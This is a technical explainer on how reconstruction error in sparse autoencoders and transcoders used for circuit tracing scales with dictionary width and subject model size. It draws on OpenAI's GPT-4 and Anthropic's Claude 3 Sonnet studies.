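# How Reconstruction Error in Replacement Models Changes with Model Size and Dictionary Width

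## How replacement models leave an unexplained remainder

Circuit tracing is a mechanistic interpretability technique for explaining how a language model arrived at a particular output. Researchers replace parts of the language model, called the *subject model*, with a substitute built from components that a person can label. They then draw a graph of which components influenced which on a single prompt. No substitute so far reproduces the original parts perfectly, and the graph represents whatever the substitute misses as nodes without an interpretation. If those nodes carry most of the influence, the graph explains little, even if the rest of it is readable.

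A larger replacement model generally leaves less of the subject model's computation unexplained, but it takes more compute to train, and a larger subject model gives it more to reproduce. How these effects trade off has to be measured. Researchers measure the unexplained remainder in several ways that can give conflicting results, so it is important to define it precisely.

### Features, dictionaries and transcoders

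A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each one. Each layer computes something from this vector, called the *residual stream*, and adds the result back to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, using a table of weights called the *attention pattern* that sets how much each token takes from each earlier one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform each token's vector separately, using many simple nonlinear units called *neurons*.

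Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as units of explanation. The standard account is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features (properties of the text, such as "written in French") than it has dimensions. The directions that represent the features then cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal case, with two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a nonlinear readout recovers both almost perfectly. Any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

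A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It rebuilds an activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the paper behind an open-source library for this kind of work, write one pair of equations for the whole family of such networks:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

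The encoder turns the incoming vector $h$, which has $d$ numbers, into a much longer list $z$ of $n$ numbers, one per dictionary feature. The function $f$ makes every entry zero or positive, and training makes most of them zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its entry in $z$, to get the prediction $\tilde h'$. The number of features $n$ is the *dictionary width*, often 32 times $d$ or more. The average number of nonzero entries on a token is *L0*. Some designs fix this number at $k$ by keeping only the $k$ largest entries, and people then report $k$ instead of L0.

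An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input. A *transcoder* uses the same two equations but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, which matters for tracing circuits. A path from one SAE feature to a later one has to pass through the MLP's nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes from input to input in a way that is hard to untangle. Shi and colleagues explain that the direct connection between two transcoder features along the residual stream is the first feature's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder direction with the second feature's encoder direction.

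A *per-layer transcoder* (PLT) feature contributes only to the MLP output of its own layer. A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their graphs on CLTs at the AI company Anthropic. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the true MLP output there, their version reads

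$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets any input below a threshold to zero and passes the rest through unchanged. Some papers report width as the number of features per layer, and others as the total across all layers. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on a small 18-layer model has 10 million features in total, or about 590,000 for each of the 17 layers that have an MLP.

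Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction term and a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \sum_\ell \|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^\ell_i\big)$$

The tanh function levels off at 1, so each strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the loss, and the penalty behaves roughly like a count of active features. Many earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the activations instead. Shi and colleagues point out that this pushes every activation below its proper size, which adds error even when the dictionary contains the right direction.

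Reducing the sparsity penalty tends to increase the reconstruction error. A higher $\lambda$ therefore gives fewer active features and a larger error, so some remainder is expected. A dictionary can miss something because it has no feature for it, or because activating the relevant feature would add more to the penalty than it would subtract from the error.

### From replacement model to attribution graph

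The *replacement model* is the subject model with all MLP outputs replaced by the transcoders' predictions. Attention layers run as usual. One way to test it is to feed it text and check whether it predicts the same next token as the subject model, but this is a harsh test because errors compound across layers. The encoder at the tenth layer, for example, receives a residual stream that already contains the errors of the earlier layers, and it was never trained on such vectors.

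Dictionaries can be quite sensitive to unfamiliar input. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an SAE with 32,768 features on single-token activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Its normalised error was 0.162 on single-token activations and 0.355 on activations averaged over a whole conversational turn. A turn average differs from a residual stream with errors in it, but both are outside the data the dictionary was trained on.

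To study one prompt closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model*. They run the subject model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators (the numbers it uses to rescale the residual stream before a layer) and its true MLP outputs. In the replacement model, they freeze the attention patterns and denominators at the recorded values. Then, at every token and layer, they add the gap between the true MLP output $y$ and the predicted output $\hat y$, $e = y - \hat y$. Each MLP output becomes $\hat y + e = y$, so all later activations and the final output match the subject model's. This remains the standard construction. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same frozen quantities and layer-specific corrections.

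The exact match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate. Even if a transcoder always predicted zero, the local replacement model would still reproduce the subject model perfectly, because the error terms would make up the whole difference ($e = y$ everywhere). The match also holds for only one prompt because, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, the error terms are specific to that input.

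Freezing the attention patterns and normalization denominators, and replacing the MLPs with transcoders, removes every nonlinearity between one feature and the next. The input to each feature is then exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier nodes. These contributions are the edges of the *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate next tokens and the errors.

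An *error node* holds the vector $e$ for one token and one layer. The subject model's MLP computed this part of its output from the residual stream, but the transcoder doesn't capture how. The local replacement model therefore includes $e$ as a recorded constant, which stays the same whatever anyone changes upstream. The node affects later nodes but nothing affects it, so it has outgoing edges and no incoming ones. Anyone who traces influence backwards ends up either at a prompt token, which completes the explanation, or at an error node, whose causes the graph doesn't include.

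Sometimes the trace stops almost at once. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malware typed in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the team could not trace where the refusal came from.

Error nodes do not cover everything that a graph leaves out. Because the method freezes the attention patterns, no error node represents why the model attended where it did. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to answer "Sally". It does not show that the model attended to that earlier word because "Aunt" came before it, and this step would be missing even from a graph with no error nodes.

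### Scoring the error nodes

How much do error nodes matter in a given graph? Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$. Its entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is the share of node $t$'s direct input that comes from node $s$. The matrix $A^2$ holds influence along two-step paths, $A^3$ along three-step paths, and the sum over all lengths is the influence matrix

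$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Influence runs only forward through the layers, so the powers of $A$ reach zero after finitely many steps and the sum is exact. The output's row of $B$ lists each node's total influence on the output across all paths. If the graph has several candidate next tokens, the team averages their rows, weighted by probability.

This gives two scores. The *replacement score* is the share of influence from input tokens to output that passes through no error node. It equals the total influence of the token embeddings on the output. The *error-node share* is one minus the replacement score. The *completeness score* is more lenient. It is the share of each node's direct input that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

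A small example shows the gap between the completeness and replacement scores. Suppose a token embedding feeds one feature, that feature feeds the output, and the feature and the output each take 20% of their input from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, since both nodes get 80% of their input from something other than error. The replacement score counts only the influence that reaches the output from the embedding through both steps, so it is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The output's row in $B$ gives the same result, with 0.64 for the embedding, 0.16 for the error node feeding the feature and 0.20 for the error node feeding the output. These sum to 1, and the error nodes' share is 36%.

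If the chain gets longer while the error per step stays the same, completeness does not change, but the replacement score falls to 0.41 with four steps and 0.17 with eight. At eight steps, error nodes account for 83% of the influence. The table also includes two smaller error rates.

| Input from error at each step | Completeness | Replacement, 2 steps | Replacement, 4 steps | Replacement, 8 steps |
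|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

So path length matters as well as error per layer. With four steps at 20% error each, halving the error raises the replacement score to 0.66, and halving the number of steps raises it to 0.64. Much of the appeal of CLTs is that they can shorten paths. A PLT graph can contain a chain of near-identical features that carry one idea from layer to layer (Ameisen and colleagues found seven "Copenhagen" steps in a row). A CLT can put the whole chain into features at the first layer, which leaves fewer steps where error can enter.

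An error node's influence also depends on its position. In the eight-step chain, the error node next to the output supplies 20% of the total influence, and the one farthest from the output supplies about 4%. Real graphs branch into short and long routes, and the replacement score adds up the surviving influence over all of them.

Both scores use absolute values, so contributions that cancel each other still count in full. If a node's features contribute +5 and −4 and an error node contributes +1, the error counts as a tenth of the input, although it supplies half of the net result. Pruning also changes the scores. Researchers usually prune a graph before they read it, and Ameisen and colleagues then count the removed nodes as error. On one acronym prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55. The website Neuronpedia uses the same two names for scores of hand-picked subgraphs.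 In those scores, according to the glossary in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), only features that someone has put into a labelled group count as explained. A score from a pruned graph or a subgraph is therefore a poor measure of the dictionary, and comparisons between dictionaries should use unpruned graphs.

### Variance, influence and output

Graph scores are one way to measure the remainder. The most common measure involves no graph. *Reconstruction error* is the squared error divided by the variance of the target:

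$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\hat y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar y\|^2}$$

FVU stands for fraction of variance unexplained, which many papers call normalised MSE (mean squared error). A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average $\bar y$. Some papers, including one by Der and colleagues, divide by the average squared length of the vector without subtracting the mean. That denominator is always at least as large, so the same dictionary can have a lower reported error.

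Researchers can also run the full replacement model and measure how far its output departs from the original model's. They can count how often the two models agree on the most likely next token, or compute the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. A third measure, "loss recovered", places the replacement model's loss on a scale between that of the intact model and that of the model with the activation knocked out. Shi and colleagues warn that some studies knock out the activation by setting it to zero and others by setting it to its mean, so their scores should be interpreted separately.

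Shi and colleagues argue that shares of activation variance, of weighted paths and of satisfactorily explained prompts have different denominators and cannot be converted into one another. They object to the way papers often treat these measurements as versions of one number, the model's "dark matter", meaning the part of its activations or computation that the dictionary leaves unexplained. The measurements differ for the 10-million-feature CLT, which leaves about 11.5% of variance unexplained, has an error-node share of 39% on one example prompt, and gives a different top token from the subject model's on half of the test prompts.

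Some of the gap arises because FVU is a squared quantity, while the weight of an edge from an error node is proportional to the error vector itself. An FVU of 0.04 corresponds to an error vector about 20% as long as the typical variation in the target. If the error's direction stays the same, FVU must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the edge weight. Longer paths widen the gap further, as in the toy chain.

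Squared error weights each direction by how much it varies, which is a poor guide to what the model uses. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which an ordinary SAE had 593 features clustered around one high-variance direction. An SAE trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations had only two. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the output, so the 593 features improved the FVU but did very little else.

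They also describe the opposite case, in which a dictionary could miss an influential component with little increase in FVU. Researchers split concept vectors into a small component, chosen for its effect on the model's later output, and a remainder. The small component accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance. Replacing it with a second concept's small component put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The exact rates deserve some caution because they come from one self-published report on proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues could identify no replication. Work on open models also supports the general point. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons of Gemma 3 4B's own MLPs and corrected the result with a trained linear map. This method achieved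 lower KL divergence than transcoders despite substantially higher FVU.

Output match is also ambiguous unless one specifies what each transcoder receives as input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) separates three protocols. In the clean-input protocol, every encoder receives the subject model's true residual stream, while in the error-propagating protocol, it receives the stream with earlier errors included. The single-layer protocol replaces one MLP at a time. A substitute that copied each MLP's computation exactly would get similar results on all three, so a large spread suggests that it does not. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), dropping one training term left the error in the hidden states low, but the output drifted substantially further from the target's when adapters replaced only some of the layers.

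Ameisen and colleagues concede that a CLT with an FVU of zero on its training data might still have learned a different function from the subject model's, and might fail on other inputs. None of the three quantities directly tests whether the functions match. The team checks this by changing a feature and seeing whether the subject model responds as the graph predicts.

### Why width means little without L0

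Letting more features fire can lower the reconstruction error without explaining anything. For example, an SAE could represent a vector of 4,000 numbers with 8,000 features, two for each number: one that fires when the number is positive and one that fires when it is negative. This SAE needs no training and reconstructs every vector exactly, with up to 4,000 features active on each token, but it only copies the vector. The equivalent for a transcoder is to use all of the MLP's own neurons as features. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that the full set of neurons gets a replacement score of 1.0, which is why they compare methods at matched L0.

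Less extreme versions of this can go unnoticed in a width comparison. When Ameisen and colleagues trained wider CLTs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, L0 rose with width unless they also raised the sparsity penalty. Had they left the penalty alone, part of any improvement would have come from the extra active features. L0 also affects what the features represent. Shi and colleagues cite work in which too few active features produced blends of correlated concepts and too many produced degenerate mixtures.

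With L0 fixed, the effect of width can be written as

$$\text{error}(n) = \text{floor} + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

which is the form, a power law plus a constant, that OpenAI researchers fitted to their autoencoders. The *error floor* is the fitted error that remains at unlimited width for that L0. The *width exponent* $\alpha$ sets how fast the reducible part falls. At $\alpha = 0.2$, halving the reducible part takes a dictionary 32 times as wide. Halving the length of the error vectors, and with it the edges out of the error nodes, takes a quarter of the squared error. Even with a floor of zero, that means a dictionary 1,024 times as wide.

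## OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoders: error against dictionary width and model size

The power law with a floor comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024). They trained SAEs of many widths on GPT-4 and on smaller models of the same family. Their widest dictionary has 16 million features for a single layer, and they trained it on 40 billion tokens. They fixed the number of active features and varied dictionary width and subject model size separately. The study doesn't include transcoders or attribution graphs, so its evidence is limited to reconstruction error at one point in a model.

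### How the team kept L0 fixed

Each SAE takes its input from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through its subject model. The team wanted a layer late enough that it should contain many features, but not so late that it mostly serves next-token prediction. They ran the models on 64 tokens of text at a time and took each vector right after layer normalisation, a rescaling step. They then subtracted the mean of its entries and scaled the result to length 1. They measured error with the FVU defined above.

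The SAEs are *TopK* SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest entries, and training minimises the squared error alone. L0 stays at $k$ when the dictionary gets wider, and no sparsity penalty needs retuning. This avoids the problem with the Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoders, where L0 crept up with width. The drawback is that every token gets exactly $k$ features, however simple or complicated it is, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not optimal.

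Wide dictionaries also tend to have many dead features, defined here as features that have not fired in 10 million tokens. Dead features count towards the width but don't reduce the error, so a dictionary with many of them would make the curve look flatter than it should. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in the team's tests. The team reduced this by starting each encoder direction parallel to the matching decoder direction, and by adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. In the 16-million-feature SAE, 7% of features were dead.

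The curve also depends on when training stops. In one series, the team aimed for the lowest error at a given compute budget. In another, which produced the width law, they trained each SAE until its error stopped improving. Wider dictionaries needed more tokens to reach that point. The number of tokens grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4 and as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small, a much smaller and older model. At an exponent of 0.65, a dictionary 16 times as wide needs about 6 times as many tokens, and each token also takes more compute to process.

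The individual fits behind these exponents are noisy, particularly for GPT-4, because the team tried only a coarse set of learning rates. The trend also cannot continue indefinitely. Each token activates $k$ features, so if the number of training tokens grows more slowly than the number of features, the average feature fires fewer times during training. Making the dictionary 16 times wider would cut that count to about 38% of its earlier value, and at unlimited width the average feature would get no training signal.

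### The joint law

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to the converged GPT-4 runs, with $n$ for the number of features in the dictionary:

$$L(n,k)=\exp(a+\beta_k\ln k+\beta_n\ln n+\gamma\ln k\,\ln n)+\exp(\zeta+\eta\ln k)$$

In the first exponential, $\gamma=-0.042$ and $\beta_n=-0.017$ set how the error changes with width, $\beta_k=0.26$ adds a dependence on $k$ alone, and the constant $a$ is $-0.50$. In the second, $\eta=-0.085$ sets how the floor changes with $k$, and the constant $\zeta$ is $-1.32$. The formula is easier to read with the exponentials worked out:

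$$L(n,k)\approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)}+0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The reducible error is the term that contains $n$. Its width exponent is $0.017+0.042\ln k$, or 0.163 at $k=32$ and 0.221 at $k=128$. Almost all of this exponent comes from $\gamma$, the interaction between width and sparsity, so extra width helps more when more features can fire. At widths above about 490 features, which include every practical dictionary, the reducible error falls as $k$ grows, because the steeper width exponent outweighs the factor $k^{0.26}$.

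The part without $n$ is the error floor. It falls very slowly as $k$ rises, by about 6% for each doubling.

The error values in this table come from putting widths into the fitted formula. None of them is a measurement.

| Active features ($k$) | Width exponent | Error, 1 million features | Error, 16 million | Error, 268 million | Floor | Widening that halves the reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
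| 32 | 0.163 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 71× |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 23× |
| 512 | 0.279 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 12× |

The 268-million column is for a dictionary 16 times wider than any the team trained. The narrower columns are probably extrapolations too, because the chart of the joint fit in the conference version, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), has labels only at 10,000 and 100,000 features on its width axis. The team also ran out of compute before the 16-million-feature SAE converged, so they left it out of the converged series. The 16-million column is therefore the fit's prediction for a fully trained dictionary of that width, and OpenAI's actual dictionary may well do worse. Rounding in the published constants adds a little more uncertainty, enough on its own to put the 71 in the top row anywhere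 from about 67 to 75.

Taken at face value, the table suggests that widening the dictionary has limited benefit. At $k=32$, the floor makes up two-thirds of the error at 16 million features, so going to 268 million lowers the total only from 0.30 to 0.26, which shortens the error vector by about 6%. At all three values of $k$, the floor makes up half of the error at 1 million features, so no width would halve that error.

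Letting more features fire reduces error far more than widening the dictionary does. With $k=128$, a dictionary of 1 million features reaches an error that would take about 70 million features at $k=32$.

Raising $k$ lengthens the list of features to read on each token. The law also holds only while $k$ is small compared with the length of the vector, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that length. In GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 numbers, the trends changed at $k=512$. Many features fired on a large share of tokens, and the error became much less sensitive to width. GPT-4's residual stream is presumably much longer, so the bottom row of the table may be fine, but it is the least reliable.

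The exponent also depends on the type of SAE. At an L0 of 128, the team found that error fell more steeply with dictionary width for TopK SAEs than for ordinary SAEs, which encourage sparsity by penalizing the sum of activations.

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a smaller study, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs on vectors that each represent the abstract of a scientific paper. With roughly 3,000 to 14,000 features and $k$ between 16 and 128, they got width exponents from 0.12 to 0.18, rising with $k$. The GPT-4 law gives 0.13 to 0.22 over the same range of $k$. The two sets of exponents aren't directly comparable, because O'Neill and colleagues fitted a power law without a floor, which lowers the exponent if a floor exists. For example, a power law without a floor drawn through the GPT-4 fit at 10,000 and 100,000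 features, with $k=32$, would have an exponent of about 0.09 instead of 0.16.

### What the floor might be made of

Adding a constant, which represents a floor on the error, improved the fits substantially. Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor. A language model's loss has one because text is partly unpredictable, but an SAE receives the same vector it has to rebuild, and a large enough dictionary could hold a separate feature for every vector.

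To explain this, the team hypothesizes that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the less structured a component is, the more slowly its error falls with width. Pure noise would be the extreme case, so the team trained SAEs with $k=32$ on random Gaussian vectors of 768 numbers. The error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 small's activations, which have the same length. With an exponent of 0.04, halving the error would take a dictionary about 34 million times as wide. Making the dictionary ten times as wide would reduce the error by only about 9%, which would be hard to distinguish from a constant in a real fit.

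If this is right, the floor is the part of the error that falls too slowly to detect over the dictionary widths researchers can feasibly train. In practice, that differs little from a hard limit.

The height of the floor is uncertain. Gao and colleagues also fitted error against training compute, written as a fraction $C$ of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and got $0.09+0.056\,C^{-0.084}$. That floor of 0.09 is about half as high as the ones in the joint law. The converged runs are meant to show the lowest error the method can reach when compute doesn't matter, so runs with a limited compute budget shouldn't have a lower floor. Unless the compute series used many more active features, at least one of the two floors must be inaccurate. Both come from extending a curve well past its data, so a figure such as 0.20 is best treated as a rough estimate.

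### Why the rest falls as a power law

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives a later theory of the reducible part of the error. It starts with a simple case in which each true feature of the model needs one dictionary entry, and the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The best dictionary with $n$ entries then holds the $n$ most common features. It misses the rest, and the sum of their frequencies falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. On this account, a small width exponent means that the model has a long tail of rare features, and each widening of the dictionary picks up rarer features than the last.

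An SAE could also produce the same curve while finding few new features. Some features are continuous, such as a position on a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss slightly by covering the circle with more entries that each fire on a shorter arc. Suppose the error from such a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ entries cover it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, most new entries go to common continuous features and few go to rare features. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features. The error would still follow a power law, but with exponent $\beta$, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the curve alone.

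Michaud and colleagues could not establish which case applies to real SAEs, but their toy experiments suggest the harmless one. When the artificial features varied in strength as well as direction, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs used about two entries per dimension, and adding more brought no improvement.

*Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the work, suggests that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of features. The joint law at $k=32$, extrapolated far beyond its fitted range, gives an error of 0.25 for a billion features and 0.22 for a trillion. The rare-feature account also helps here, because so small a drop is compatible with OpenAI's claim if most of the added features are very rare. A concept that appears once in ten million tokens contributes almost nothing to the total variance, so a dictionary could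 gain a great many such concepts with hardly any change in FVU, even though each would matter a lot on the prompt where it appears.

### How much of the improvement is a looser bottleneck

Gao and colleagues warn that comparing errors across widths is not quite fair, because a wider dictionary loosens the SAE's bottleneck even when $k$ stays the same. Part of the fall in error with width may therefore come from the looser bottleneck rather than from better features.

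Choosing which 32 features fire out of 1 million carries about 522 bits of information, and choosing 32 out of 16 million carries about 650. Not counting the features' strengths, the wider SAE can therefore describe each vector in about a quarter more detail, even if the extra features mean nothing. An infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active feature, by having one feature per vector. The team calls this solution "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

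To check whether the extra features were meaningful, the team ran tests that didn't depend on reconstruction, mostly in GPT-2 small. They used 61 classification tasks to see whether any single feature matched a known property of the text, such as its sentiment or language. They tested how well short token patterns described when a feature fires. They also removed features one at a time and counted how many output tokens changed noticeably. Wider dictionaries generally did better on all of these tests, so a looser bottleneck is unlikely to explain all of the drop in error. How much it does explain is unknown.

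A smaller error isn't much use in a graph unless the features are also understandable. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-2 small with each feature's activation replaced by a guess based on its token-pattern explanation. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a baseline that looks only at the current token, but the patterns still left most of what the SAE had reconstructed unexplained. The team used crude explanations because they took little compute, and better ones would presumably recover more. But the team also reports that many activations of the GPT-4 features don't have a single clear meaning. The error-node share of an attribution graph built from such features would understate how much of the graph is unexplained, because it counts only the error nodes.

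### Larger subject models need wider dictionaries

To test the effect of subject model size, OpenAI trained SAEs with $k=32$ on a series of models with GPT-4's architecture and training set-up. The smallest used about a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and the largest was GPT-4 itself. Larger models needed more features to reach the same error. Their width exponent was also worse, so the extra width they need grows as the target error falls.

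Gao and colleagues published this result as a set of curves, without a formula or exponents for the individual models. The curves cover widths from around 10,000 to 100,000 features, and the error axis runs from above 0.6 down to about 0.2. Under the joint law, GPT-4's error is 0.53 with 10,000 features and 0.43 with 100,000. The lowest errors on the chart must therefore belong to much smaller models, which, from a rough reading of the chart, probably reach around half of GPT-4's error with a dictionary of the same width.

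GPT-2 small has an exponent of about 0.26, which means that halving the reducible error takes a dictionary 14 times as wide, compared with 71 times for GPT-4 at $k=32$. But GPT-2 small belongs to a different family, and the team took its activations three-quarters of the way through the model. The 0.26 may also be an average over several values of $k$, as some of the team's other fits are. The GPT-4 exponent averages 0.22 over the five values of $k$ in its chart, so if the 0.26 is an average too, most of the gap disappears.

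The worse exponent may be partly due to the fixed $k$. The team held $k$, the relative depth of the layer and the context length constant across models. The residual stream presumably had more dimensions in larger models, so 32 features had to cover a larger space. A more capable model may also represent more things at once on each token. Either would raise the error at $k=32$ even if the dictionary contained every feature.

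So the experiment can't separate a need for wider dictionaries from a need for more active features, which matters when extrapolating to a frontier model. On GPT-4, halving the reducible error takes a dictionary 71 times as wide at $k=32$, but 23 times as wide at $k=128$. Raising $k$ might similarly offset part of the effect of model size on error, but it would make the graphs harder to read, since each token would have more active features.

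### Splicing the dictionary into GPT-4

The team also tested how the reconstruction error affects GPT-4's predictions. They replaced the residual stream at the chosen layer with the 16-million-feature SAE's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers as usual. The resulting model's loss on text matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The same SAE looks nearly perfect on an older metric, "loss recovered", where it scores 98.2%. This metric's baseline is the loss when the activation is set to zero. Zeroing the whole residual stream erases everything the model has computed so far, which raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction recovers most of the difference. If zeroing added a hypothetical 10 to the loss, a score of 98.2% would still leave an increase of 0.18, which can be as large as the difference between two generations of language models.

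The compute comparison, by contrast, makes the error look larger than it is. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a fairly modest increase in loss corresponds to a tenfold cut in compute. That cut does not mean the SAE lost 90% of GPT-4's knowledge. The comparison is still more useful than one with a broken model, because it uses a model that could exist.

The 10% figure is hard to compare with the error of a full replacement model. Replacing the residual stream at one layer is drastic, because nearly everything the earlier layers computed has to pass through the reconstruction. Replacing an MLP output changes only what one layer adds to the stream, but a full replacement model replaces the MLP output at every layer, and the errors compound. The figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how well a set of transcoders would do on GPT-4.

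The splicing tests also support FVU as a measure, within limits. When Gao and colleagues kept L0 fixed and changed only the width, FVU had a clean power-law relation with both the KL divergence and the increase in loss, so lower error means better predictions in such comparisons. The relation did not hold when they changed $k$ after training. It also differed between types of SAE, since TopK gave a smaller increase in loss than other designs at the same FVU.

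### One layer and short contexts

The joint law describes a single layer, and other layers behave differently. In GPT-2 small, FVU rose through the network and then fell over the last two layers, but the damage to the model's predictions kept growing through those layers. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the law separately at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models and found that the width exponent varies from layer to layer.

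The 64-token contexts probably also make the reported error lower than it would be on longer texts. Tokens later in a text were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the residual stream holds more features by then, and attribution graphs often involve prompts longer than 64 tokens. Gao and colleagues worry that such short contexts miss GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

The largest difference from circuit tracing is that these autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream, while transcoders predict MLP outputs. A transcoder has to compute one layer's contribution from a different vector, whereas an autoencoder on the residual stream reproduces its own input, the sum of the contributions so far, through a bottleneck. The team also trained some SAEs on what individual layers of GPT-2 small add to the stream. Their error peaked around layer 6 of 12, while the error on the residual stream itself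 kept rising until near the end.

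## Claude 3 Sonnet: how many features a large dictionary still misses

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time, and checked whether each had features for particular cities, animals, foods and chemical elements. This let them identify concepts a dictionary lacked, which its reconstruction error doesn't show. The rarer a concept was in the training text, the wider the dictionary had to be to have a feature for it.

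### Three dictionaries and their dead features

The SAEs reconstruct the residual stream halfway through the model. All three explained at least 65% of its variance (an FVU of at most 0.35), with fewer than 300 features active per token on average. Many features in the wider dictionaries were dead by OpenAI's test, meaning they didn't activate over 10 million tokens.

| Width (one layer) | Dead features | Live features |
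|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live features. Some features counted as dead could be working features for very rare concepts that did not activate over 10 million tokens, but this probably explains few of them. In OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE, only 7% of features were dead. Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates* reported under 1% for the training recipe used on Sonnet, so the problem seems to have appeared as the team scaled up.

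The study reports only the bounds above, with no curve of error against width to compare with OpenAI's. The team left the units off some plots to protect a commercial model. It trained all three SAEs with the same sparsity penalty, which doesn't hold L0 constant. The April notes mention cases where halving the number of features and doubling the training changed the error by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

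### The coverage test

To test a concept, the team gave Sonnet a short phrase ending with it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features fired on the last token. They took the five that fired most strongly and had Sonnet explain what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any of the explanations named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the feature responds to. An explanation that mentioned "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but it would just pass with "especially" in place of "such as".

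Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many parts of the city, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The 60% is a rough figure. A borough would count as missing if its feature was only the sixth strongest on the prompt, and could also count as missing if Sonnet's explanation was poor. But a feature for only part of a borough would count as a success.

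### Concept frequency and width

The team then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with largely unambiguous one-word names and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The counts contain some errors because some names have other meanings. For example, "lead" is also a verb.

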